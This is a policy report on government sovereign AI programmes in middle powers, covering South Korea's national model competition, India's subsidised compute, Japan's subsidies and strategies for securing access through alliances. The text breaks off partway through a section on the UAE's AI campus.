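# Sovereign AI programmes in middle powers: their aims and their economic and political effects

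## What sovereign AI means and who is pursuing it

Sovereign AI is a government-backed effort to gain more national control over the computing power, models or data behind artificial intelligence, for stated strategic reasons. Public investment in these efforts increased after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such projects outside the United States and China. The index had one entry in January 2023. By June 2026 it had 184, across 67 countries and the European Union, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

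Few of these governments expect to match the United States and China. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, treats some dependence on the two countries' technology as unavoidable for everyone else. Governments can still control some parts of the technology more than others.

### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of supply, which policy writers call the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, data, models, and applications. A country can be strong in one layer and rely entirely on foreign suppliers in another.

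Energy is the bottom layer. According to Chatham House, the power needed to train frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, doubles every year. Supply can depend on distant events. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, the research group Epoch AI judged in *Geopolitics of AI* that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though probably without derailing the wider build-up.

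Training and running AI models requires processing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Most users rent chips from cloud companies. Chatham House found that most countries depend almost entirely on American cloud providers, chiefly Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services.

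Supposedly global training datasets often come mainly from Western and English-language sources (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*). Speakers of a language with little training data depend on foreign developers to decide whether collecting more is worth the effort. Training turns the data into parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so most national projects adapt an open-weight model, whose parameters others can download and modify. Meta's Llama is the most common starting point.

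The last layer is applications, such as a tax office's chatbot. Many connect through an application programming interface (API) to a foreign model that runs on its developer's systems, so they work only as long as the developer's terms allow. However, Stanford HAI considers this layer less concentrated than compute or models, which gives smaller countries more room to specialise.

### Where the compute and the leading models are

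In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

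Policy papers often repeat older figures of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, or 90% combined, which come from Epoch AI's records of GPU clusters as of May 2025. The newer 10% figure for China is based on chip flows instead, so the drop from 15% is not evidence that China lost ground. China's share is also uncertain because Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into the country through 2025 would equal roughly a third of its total compute.

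Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips under the company that owns them, regardless of who rents them. A new American-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore raises Malaysia's share of compute by location and the American company's share by ownership.

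Each country's share of AI models depends on how they are counted. Stanford HAI lists 1,618 publicly documented models from the United States by 2025, 849 from China, 666 from Europe and Central Asia, and 330 from the rest of East Asia and the Pacific. The United States and China together have about two-thirds of the total. But this tally counts a small research model the same as a frontier one, and it omits the smaller African-language models. The two countries have a larger share of training compute. They account for nearly all of the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg with data to August 2026.

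### Middle powers and the meanings of sovereignty

Chatham House uses "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but aim to influence its development, deployment and governance. Its sample of sixteen ranges from Singapore, third in the 2024 Global AI Index of national AI capacity, to Vietnam, 58th. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for non-great powers in general. Any state can declare an aim, so the rest of this report defines a middle power more strictly, as a state that cannot match the two leaders in AI but has the means to influence how AI is built, used or governed. Those means might include cheap energy, a chip industry, or a market large enough that foreign firms follow its rules. Some of the 67 countries in the CNAS index would have difficulty meeting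 this definition.

"Sovereignty" causes more trouble, because people who use the word can mean quite different things by it.

Some take sovereign AI to mean self-sufficiency. South Korea's lead AI strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, which Chatham House explains as control from end to end, with no critical part in the hands of a foreign company or government. No country meets this standard if it is taken literally. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas. Tanner and colleagues call full-stack sovereignty structurally infeasible for almost any country, and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, also disputes the idea of exclusive control over frontier technology.

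Others care mainly about legal control, meaning whose courts and ministries can give orders to the company that runs the system. The usual example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored abroad. On this view, a data centre outside Toronto does little for Canadian sovereignty if an American company operates it, and a Canadian government white paper of November 2025 raised a similar concern about data stored in the country. Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a domestic headquarters nor a domestic factory establishes government control by itself. They divided the supply chain into 137 elements and found that Swiss-headquartered companies have links to nine recorded positions in it, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position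 through its own firms and four on its territory.

The third meaning is the ability to choose. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that strengthen a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, and they reject literal autarky. Stanford HAI's definition is similar. Under this meaning, a country can rely on foreign suppliers and still count as sovereign, provided it could switch, refuse or bargain. This is the most realistic of the three meanings but the hardest to test, since nearly any policy could be said to widen a government's options. It also suits the foreign suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutions behind the Tanner report, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. According to the report, donations did not influence its findings.

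This report defines sovereign AI by what governments attempt, whether or not they achieve self-sufficiency, legal control or more choice. A project that relies on Nvidia chips therefore still counts.

### Why governments pursue it

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* names four drivers, which often overlap: security, the economy, culture and autonomy.

The security argument for sovereign AI is that relying on foreign providers could let outsiders interrupt or read a state's critical systems. Tanner and colleagues give the example of an army that analyses its data on a foreign company's AI cloud and so risks intelligence leaks and remote interference. Governments have similar worries about AI that manages power grids or emergency response.

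Governments that make the economic argument fear that their countries will merely consume foreign AI while the valuable firms and jobs develop elsewhere. Their aims differ. Vietnam wants to be among Southeast Asia's top four countries in AI research and applications by 2030, while Japan is partly looking for a way to cope with a sharply shrinking workforce, Chatham House reports. Imported systems could do much to meet Japan's goal but would do less for Vietnam's.

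Language and culture matter most as reasons for building sovereign AI where foreign models serve people badly or reflect another country's politics. Singapore's SEA-LION project builds models for Southeast Asian languages, in part to avoid what its backers saw as a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, which must conform to "core socialist" values.

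The last motive is freedom from foreign pressure. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, remarked that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage." American conduct strengthens this motive as much as Chinese conduct does. Tanner and colleagues cite export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons), tariff threats against allies, and talk of military force over Greenland. The United States issued a broad framework for AI chip exports in January 2025 and revoked it that May.

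Governments give these reasons in strategies and speeches, but they may have others. Tanner and colleagues warn that the language of sovereignty can disguise protectionism, or censorship and surveillance by the state's own security agencies. They also list influence over international rules as a separate motive.

One programme can serve several of these ends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates why a state pursues sovereign AI from how it does so. It groups motives under national interest (security and prosperity together), technological sovereignty (control over sensitive data and critical infrastructure, and less reliance on foreign technology) and soft power (influence through values and culture). To assess how a state pursues sovereign AI, it examines which parts of the stack the country builds and which it gets from abroad.

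| Country | Main motives, according to CSET | Developed at home | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | National interest, technological sovereignty, soft power | Indian-language models, datasets, public compute facilities | Nvidia and AMD for GPUs; Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of the cloud |
| France | Technological sovereignty | Mistral's models, early chip design | Nvidia and AMD for chips |
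| Singapore | Soft power | Southeast Asian language models, AI governance | Advanced chips; Google and Alibaba for cloud services |

India is the clearest case. Its government funds compute, datasets, start-ups, safety frameworks and training through the IndiaAI Mission. A model for Indian languages can reach citizens whom English-language systems serve poorly, give local firms something to build on, and remain under Indian terms of use. But the programme leaves India dependent on American companies for chips. CSET calls such mixtures "partial sovereignty" and expects them to remain the norm.

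The labels in the table are judgements based on national documents and leaders' statements. Chatham House classes Singapore's Smart Nation initiative as aimed at better public services, a motive that CSET's scheme does not list separately.

### Counting the programmes

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it meets three criteria. The project must have material government support, which means both a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a contribution in money or in kind. It must explicitly aim to treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. It must also receive at least $2 million in public contributions for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ambition.

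Many governments publish no budget for individual projects. In these cases, CNAS looks for a documented route for public capital to reach the project, and for signs of scale such as hardware or model size. It acknowledges that this holds open and secretive governments to different standards of evidence. CNAS excludes the United States and China, purely regulatory schemes, and routine purchases of commercial AI. Compute must be located in the country or its region, but the vendor may be foreign.

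Of the 184 projects in the June 2026 data, 59% are infrastructure, such as supercomputers and subsidised access to GPUs, 32% are models and 9% are datasets or data-sharing platforms. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80% of the 41 projects added in the first half of 2026. India has the most projects, with eleven. The ten countries that joined the index in that half-year, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, are all lower- or middle-income economies. 40% of the countries in the index have just one project, and CNAS notes that only a handful, such as India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

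Projects that are counted equally can differ enormously in size. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, with a listed budget of $3.54 billion, is one entry, and so is a University of Cape Town computing facility with a grant of about $4.2 million. The count also includes projects that are not yet running. CNAS marks projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced ones may never materialise.

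The money is much more concentrated than the projects. CNAS estimates that ten countries account for roughly 90% of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

CNAS adds together announced plans, signals of government intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already paid out, because its source documents do not consistently distinguish them. None of these totals therefore measures money spent, and a government that announces large plans can rank above one that spends more. The totals also leave out undisclosed budgets. South Korea supported a 519-billion-parameter model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, but the amount is not public and so is not counted in the country's total. Counting only contracts gives far smaller sums. Stanford HAI found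 about $3.7 billion in European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, slightly more than the listed budget of the Abu Dhabi cloud.

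## The case for building national models and computing power

Some governments, including those of South Korea, India and Japan, respond to dependence on foreign AI by paying for domestic GPU data centres and for language models that local organisations train. South Korea has the strictest rules, requiring companies to train their models from scratch rather than start from another developer's parameters.

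### Why build

Supporters argue that AI is becoming basic infrastructure, like roads or electricity. South Korea's official AI plan for 2026 to 2028, the national AI strategy committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), proposes an "AI highway" that would give anyone in the country enough computing power and data to develop AI services. It calls for the government to acquire at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028, rather than by 2030 as previously planned.

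Whoever owns infrastructure sets the terms of its use and keeps the income. The Korean committee warns that relying on foreign chips will probably create supply risks and send value abroad. It also proposes a Korean cybersecurity model, partly to avoid depending on the big technology companies' general-purpose models and partly to keep information about threats inside the country. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Joshi (2026) argues more generally that a country cannot fully protect its data or capture AI's economic value if foreign actors own, operate or govern the underlying systems.

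Some ministers also see the matter as urgent. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, wrote in September 2026 that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider. *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung called a Korean model a national strategic asset in his November budget speech.

Builders also argue that a country learns to make AI only by making it. Published papers describe a model's design, but engineers have to find out for themselves how to keep a thousand GPUs running together for weeks, which data to leave out, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. If so, the experience is worth paying for even when the first model disappoints. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean phone company SK Telecom lists stable large-scale training and reproducible pipelines among its achievements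 and presents them as a foundation for frontier work.

There is some evidence of such learning. The Korean start-up Upstage raised its score on a test of Korean office work from 3.4 to 86.8 between its first and second Solar Open models, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). However, other developers also improved over the same period and published many of their methods, so it is unclear how much of Upstage's gain came from experience with its first model or from public support.

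The last part of the argument is that foreign models can be inefficient in local languages. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokeniser designed mainly for English cuts Korean or Hindi into more fragments, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. As with training data, a small market gives foreign companies little reason to fix this. Upstage includes an efficient tokeniser among the methods it thinks developers could reuse for other underserved languages.

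Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is one of the best-known advocates of national AI, and his company sells the hardware for it. He told the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. These purchases weaken the claim that countries that build their own AI keep the income from it, though Huang's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money into a frontier model from 2027. About 3.9 trillion won of that, more than four-fifths, is for 10,000 American-designed Nvidia GPUs, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

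### South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project

South Korea launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025 as a competition. The target was a Korean language model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. That August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The ministry praised them for pursuing "the essence of sovereign AI" by building their models from scratch, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

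In each consortium, a lead developer works with companies and universities that supply data, chips or customers. SK Telecom's includes the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and Seoul National University. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry planned to spend about 200 billion won (roughly $150 million) on GPUs, research and data for the five teams. In return, the teams proposed to let other companies use their models commercially.

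The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months and drop the weakest, so that more computing power would go to fewer developers. By the second half of 2026, each remaining team was due to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Officials valued six months' use at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in all (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). These are estimated rental costs, not actual government spending.

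#### An example: A.X K1

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters in a "mixture-of-experts" design. The network contains 192 sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. One additional shared expert processes every token. Only 33 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs much less computation to train and run than its full size suggests.

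SK Telecom chose the model's size with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs that predict how performance changes with parameters and data. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the company worked within a fixed computing budget and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

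6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

SK Telecom's project to build A.X K1, which it released as an open-weight model, lasted around four months. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, took about 73 days. The company started with 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs and later used 1,536, so pretraining took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU-hours.

According to CNAS, SK Telecom procured these GPUs itself. As far as the public record shows, the government's grants did not cover most of the model's cost.

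Its successor, A.X K2, followed in August 2026 with 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active. SK Telecom pretrained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took almost a fifth less computation than its predecessor. The company attributes the reduction to a smaller but better selection of data. This fits the argument for learning by building, since a team can hardly judge which data it can leave out until it has trained a model once.

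#### The dispute over "from scratch"

LG came first in the ministry's first evaluation, in January 2026, and Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated. Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs South Korea's best-known search engine, lost its place because of where some of its model's parameters came from.

Naver's model handled video and sound as well as text, using encoders that convert images or audio into a form the language model can process. Naver took its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and did not train them further. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that a team had to initialise its model's parameters and then form them through its own training. After the ministry had finished its evaluation, Naver answered that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small.

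Ryu encouraged the use of open-source software and called external encoders common in development, but he ruled out "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Upstage and SK Telecom had also faced criticism, in their case over how they credited earlier work. The experts treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams through.

The rule makes most sense if the point of the project is to learn by building. Naver could have kept running the borrowed encoders in South Korea, so using them gave up little national control, and it did not obviously make the model worse for Korean users. But it let Naver's engineers skip part of the model's training. A government that cared only about control or service quality would have had less reason to eliminate the company.

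Even under the ministry's rule, independence is a matter of degree. A.X K1 uses an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. Upstage took the starting values for about 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters from its own previous model, which fits the rule because Upstage had trained that model too. After the dispute, the ministry said it would score teams on how much of the training they had done themselves.

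#### The second evaluation

The start-up Motif Technologies won the vacant place in a further selection round. The ministry eliminated it in August 2026, although its Motif 3 model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of AI benchmarks. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry called Motif 3 the best model from any country outside the United States and China.

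Motif objected, and the ministry published the scores, which Kim (2026) set out in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

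The user score combined a panel of 49 heads of AI start-ups with one of 185 members of the public. Without the scores from both panels, Motif would have come second and LG last. Motif suspected that people who knew which company had made each model might have favoured the famous companies. The ministry stressed, correctly, that the public panel alone did not change the outcome, since Motif would still have finished last without it.

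The ministry had reason to give usefulness a lot of weight, because a national model achieves little if nobody wants to use it. But the result fits poorly with the original target, which was about performance. It also makes the project's contribution harder to judge. Motif, a small company that joined months after the others, beat three better-known teams on the index.

#### A second programme for the frontier

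The three remaining teams are now in the third evaluation, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. The project may matter less by then, because the government confirmed in October 2026 that it plans a separate frontier AI programme, due to begin in March 2027.

Ryu explained the change in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. He said that support of about 1,000 GPUs per company could not keep pace with frontier models, and that the companies and experts he consulted agreed South Korea should concentrate its resources. The new programme would provide more than 10,000 GPUs. The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, and private investors would have to match its investment.

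Bae told parliament that he had originally planned to give this work to the competition's two finalists. He opened it to other companies because support on that scale might look like favouritism, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, still feared that a single company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital would have a monopoly.

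South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, around 85% more than in 2026, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). This includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to start work on a top-tier model. The frontier programme has not yet chosen a developer. So far, South Korea has produced a set of large open-weight models, including A.X K2, Solar Open 2 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0.

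### India: renting out subsidised GPUs

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion), about 44% of it for computing power. The government signs up private cloud companies, agrees prices with them, and pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, instead of running one large national data centre. The first target was 10,000 GPUs. By early 2026 officials put the pool at more than 38,000, which includes all GPUs that companies have offered for rent, whether or not they are in use.

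The mission also supports model developers. In April 2025 the government picked Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, develops text, speech and document models for India's 22 officially listed languages. It presented a 17-billion-parameter model at the same summit.

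Unlike South Korea, India does not base its national effort on a knockout competition, and it does not insist on owning the machines. Joshi describes an agreement from the same month under which G42, a state-owned technology group in the United Arab Emirates, will install a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. The Emirates will pay for it, and India will provide the legal framework, including a requirement to store data in the country. The two governments formalised the agreement in May 2026.

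If the project goes ahead as planned, Indian researchers will get one of the country's most powerful AI systems without Indian taxpayers paying for it. That serves the aims of local access and legal control. It does much less to keep the income in India, because the capital is Emirati and the chips are American.

### Japan: subsidies for cloud companies and developers

Japan pays private companies at two layers of the AI stack. For computing power, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidises domestic cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out from data centres in Japan. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) in subsidies for five of these companies, with the largest share for Sakura Internet.

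To support model development, METI works with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. Their GENIAC programme, which began in February 2024, covers part of developers' computing costs. The developers can pursue quite narrow aims. According to NEDO's project summaries, the company ABEJA plans two language models, one with at most 50 billion parameters and one with at most 10 billion. ABEJA wants the larger model to lead the world on specific business tasks, and the smaller one to perform well enough at a low running cost. Another company, AIdeaLab, plans three video-generation models, including a lightweight one for Japanese.

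ABEJA planned to train an existing model further, and has since published a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. The South Korean ministry would not have accepted this as sovereign. For Japan, this approach is a cheaper way to get a useful product, and ABEJA's engineers still learn how to adapt and run a large model, though not how to create one.

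ABEJA intends to publish some of its code, models and methods, keep its most specialised version private, and sell the results through its own business platform. This makes the subsidy partly industrial policy for Japanese software companies. Japan ranks high in CNAS's index, but the total includes plans, so the ranking is weak evidence of what Japan has delivered.

### Is a model behind the frontier worth building?

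The most serious objection is that the models these programmes produce trail the best American and Chinese ones, and that users will prefer the better product. In November 2026, a senior Korean official said that the best Korean model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for the United States and 60 for China, as 안 (2026) reported in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. Motif 3, which the ministry had eliminated in August, had scored 47, while the best of the three remaining teams had scored 37.

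This is well short of the 95% target on any interpretation, although index points are not percentages of capability. The ministry had earlier reported better results by comparing models with targets the companies set for themselves. Korean consumers also clearly prefer ChatGPT, which about 91% of the country's AI app users used in October 2026.

The builders reply that a national model does not need to be the best if it is good enough for the job and under national control. SK Telecom calls A.X K1 a "practical, controllable foundation model". Bae made the same case when Nam and others reported doubts about the project: "Not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model." Companies also have to consider cost, speed, security and specialisation. A bank that sorts loan documents, for example, may prefer a cheaper model that runs on its own machines. Solar Open 2 supports this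 argument, since on Upstage's test of Korean office work it roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model more than six times its size.

This answers the objection about the frontier, but not the harder objection that a Korean bank can also download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on its own machines and adapt it to Korean. Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, as 서 reported, and said that the project's next goal should be AI that users choose. Wanting an adequate model that one can control is therefore a reason to have an open-weight model, but not necessarily to train one from scratch. Builders need another reason to justify the extra cost. They might distrust the foreign developer, expect it to stop releasing open models, or value the engineering experience for its own sake.

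The South Korean government no longer relies only on the "good enough" reply. Bae says the frontier programme is necessary to respond to cyberattacks and to tackle problems that earlier AI could not solve. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both programmes, because companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the first project was also supposed to produce a frontier model, and that the frontier will have moved again by next year.

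Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete with American companies on equal terms. He hopes that about 5 trillion won of public money, matched by private investment, will produce a model comparable to China's best open ones, and he thinks this could be worth the cost. But those Chinese models are free to download, so if Ryu's target is right, most of the return on the investment will have to come from the skills South Korea gains and from protection in case such models become unavailable or unsafe to use.

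## The case for securing access through alliances and supply-chain leverage

Governments that depend on foreign AI can also bargain for reliable access to the best systems instead of paying for a substitute. They can try to ensure that suppliers would lose something by cutting them off. A government might offer land and electricity for data centres, invest in American AI companies, or control a component that chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this approach. The United Kingdom is doing something similar but has less to trade.

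### Why supporters prefer access to independence

Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that trying to become self-sufficient in AI is unrealistic for most countries and can backfire, because a country without the best systems becomes less able to defend itself or run public services than countries that use them. They describe a trade-off between control at home, access to frontier systems, and consistency across industrial, regulatory and diplomatic policy, and say that no state can maximise all three.

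But access that a supplier can withdraw at will offers little security. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named one form of this problem "weaponised interdependence". Economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and states with authority over those hubs can use them to watch others or shut them out. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the theory to computing power, where the hubs are mostly American.

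One way for a country to secure access to AI is to ensure that cutting it off would also hurt the supplier. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gain leverage from the United States' need for them in its competition with China. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, adopt American AI widely, and invest in the laboratories that develop it. Wide adoption gives American companies more revenue to lose, but it also gives the adopting country more to lose. Unless that country's market is very large, a cut-off would hurt it far more than the supplier.

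Tanner and colleagues propose a more cautious version, which they call managed interdependence, in which a country accepts foreign suppliers but chooses which dependencies to reduce, spread or offset. They suggest that a government ask four questions about each layer of the AI stack. Would losing it hold up everything else? Could policy improve the country's position within three to five years? Do alternative suppliers exist? If the country has to rely on foreign suppliers, can contracts, regulation or technical design limit the damage?

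A country that buys Nvidia GPUs has few other sellers to turn to and cannot produce its own within five years, and losing access to the chips would hold up the rest of its AI programme. It can still keep spare stock and write software that runs on more than one type of chip. A tax office's chatbot is much easier to protect, because the office can require the contractor to make the underlying model replaceable. Assessing dependencies in this way helps a government spend sensibly, but it gives suppliers no reason to keep their promises.

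### Chatham House's four pathways

Chatham House divides the options into specialising, aligning, pooling (which it calls "sharing") and hedging.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Chatham House advises governments to audit their industries for promising niches, concentrate investment on one or two of them, and trade what they have for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. Governments also need the legal power to block foreign takeovers. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss, though many people at the time took it as a vote of confidence in British AI. The advice is hard to follow, since a government would have had to recognise DeepMind's importance years before ChatGPT.

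Aligning means committing to either the United States or China in exchange for access, security and lower costs. It is quick, and it suits countries that have few engineers or face a serious military threat. But the junior partner loses access to the rival's technology and has few options if its patron's priorities change. Chatham House therefore recommends that junior partners sign written agreements specifying when either side may suspend the arrangement, and that they have enough domestic expertise to leave it.

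Middle powers can buy compute, write rules and negotiate as a group, as the European Union's members partly do. A group is harder to isolate than a single country, provided its members can agree.

A country can hedge by buying from several foreign suppliers and building its own systems only where it most needs independence. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and supports Japanese-language models for government use. Singapore deals with both American and Chinese suppliers. Hedging requires engineers who can make incompatible systems work together and procurement rules that prevent any one vendor from becoming irreplaceable. It may also make every supplier suspicious, especially in defence.

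Countries can combine some of these options. A country that specialises can also align with a patron or join a group, and its speciality gives it bargaining power either way. Aligning and hedging are much harder to combine, because the patron may demand that the country give up its other suppliers.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of access depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, sorts possible futures by the speed of progress in frontier models and by the "frontier premium", meaning how far the best systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones. When the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best model can switch to one that is nearly as good.

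The article describes "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large gap. The names of the other three scenarios point to the remaining combinations, and the two variables suggest what a middle power would want in each:

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Implication for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The United States can and probably will restrict its best systems, so a country needs something the US cannot easily do without |
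| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Suppliers can ration access by country, so formal agreements and good relations matter most, and there is more time to negotiate them |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Nearly everyone can get powerful AI, so the danger lies in failing to reorganise companies, public services and defences quickly enough |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Good models are cheap, so countries gain mainly by using them well, and an expensive national model is a poor purchase |

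In the Chokepoint World scenario, developers prevent rivals from copying their models, and American export controls help preserve the lead in chips. Allies might lobby for privileged access for their government agencies, while the public would get much less access. Carnegie sees the beginnings of such a system in June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

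Winter-Levy et al. conclude that supply-chain leverage is worth having in almost every scenario and matters most in the dangerous ones. This is reasonable as insurance, but leverage costs money to build, and in the two scenarios with a small gap a government might gain more by spending that money on AI adoption.

It is unclear which scenario the world is in now. In November 2026 the best Chinese model was three points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests a small premium for ordinary work. But the US government considered some models' hacking abilities serious enough to restrict those models, which suggests a larger premium in cybersecurity. The same country could be in Adopt for Advantage for office software and in Chokepoint World for cyber defence. The two variables also affect each other, as Carnegie acknowledges, because progress that relies on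 huge amounts of compute tends to widen the leader's advantage.

A middle power's access also depends on why its supplier values AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world in which AI's main value is military from one in which it is economic. A great power can keep a military advantage to itself, but it benefits from an economic one only by spreading AI through its economy, and ideally to its allies too. A middle power's access is therefore safer if AI turns out to be mainly a commercial technology.

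### The Gulf: energy and capital in return for chips

The UAE has money, land and energy, and wants advanced chips. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned ten-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati technology group G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, close enough for fast service.

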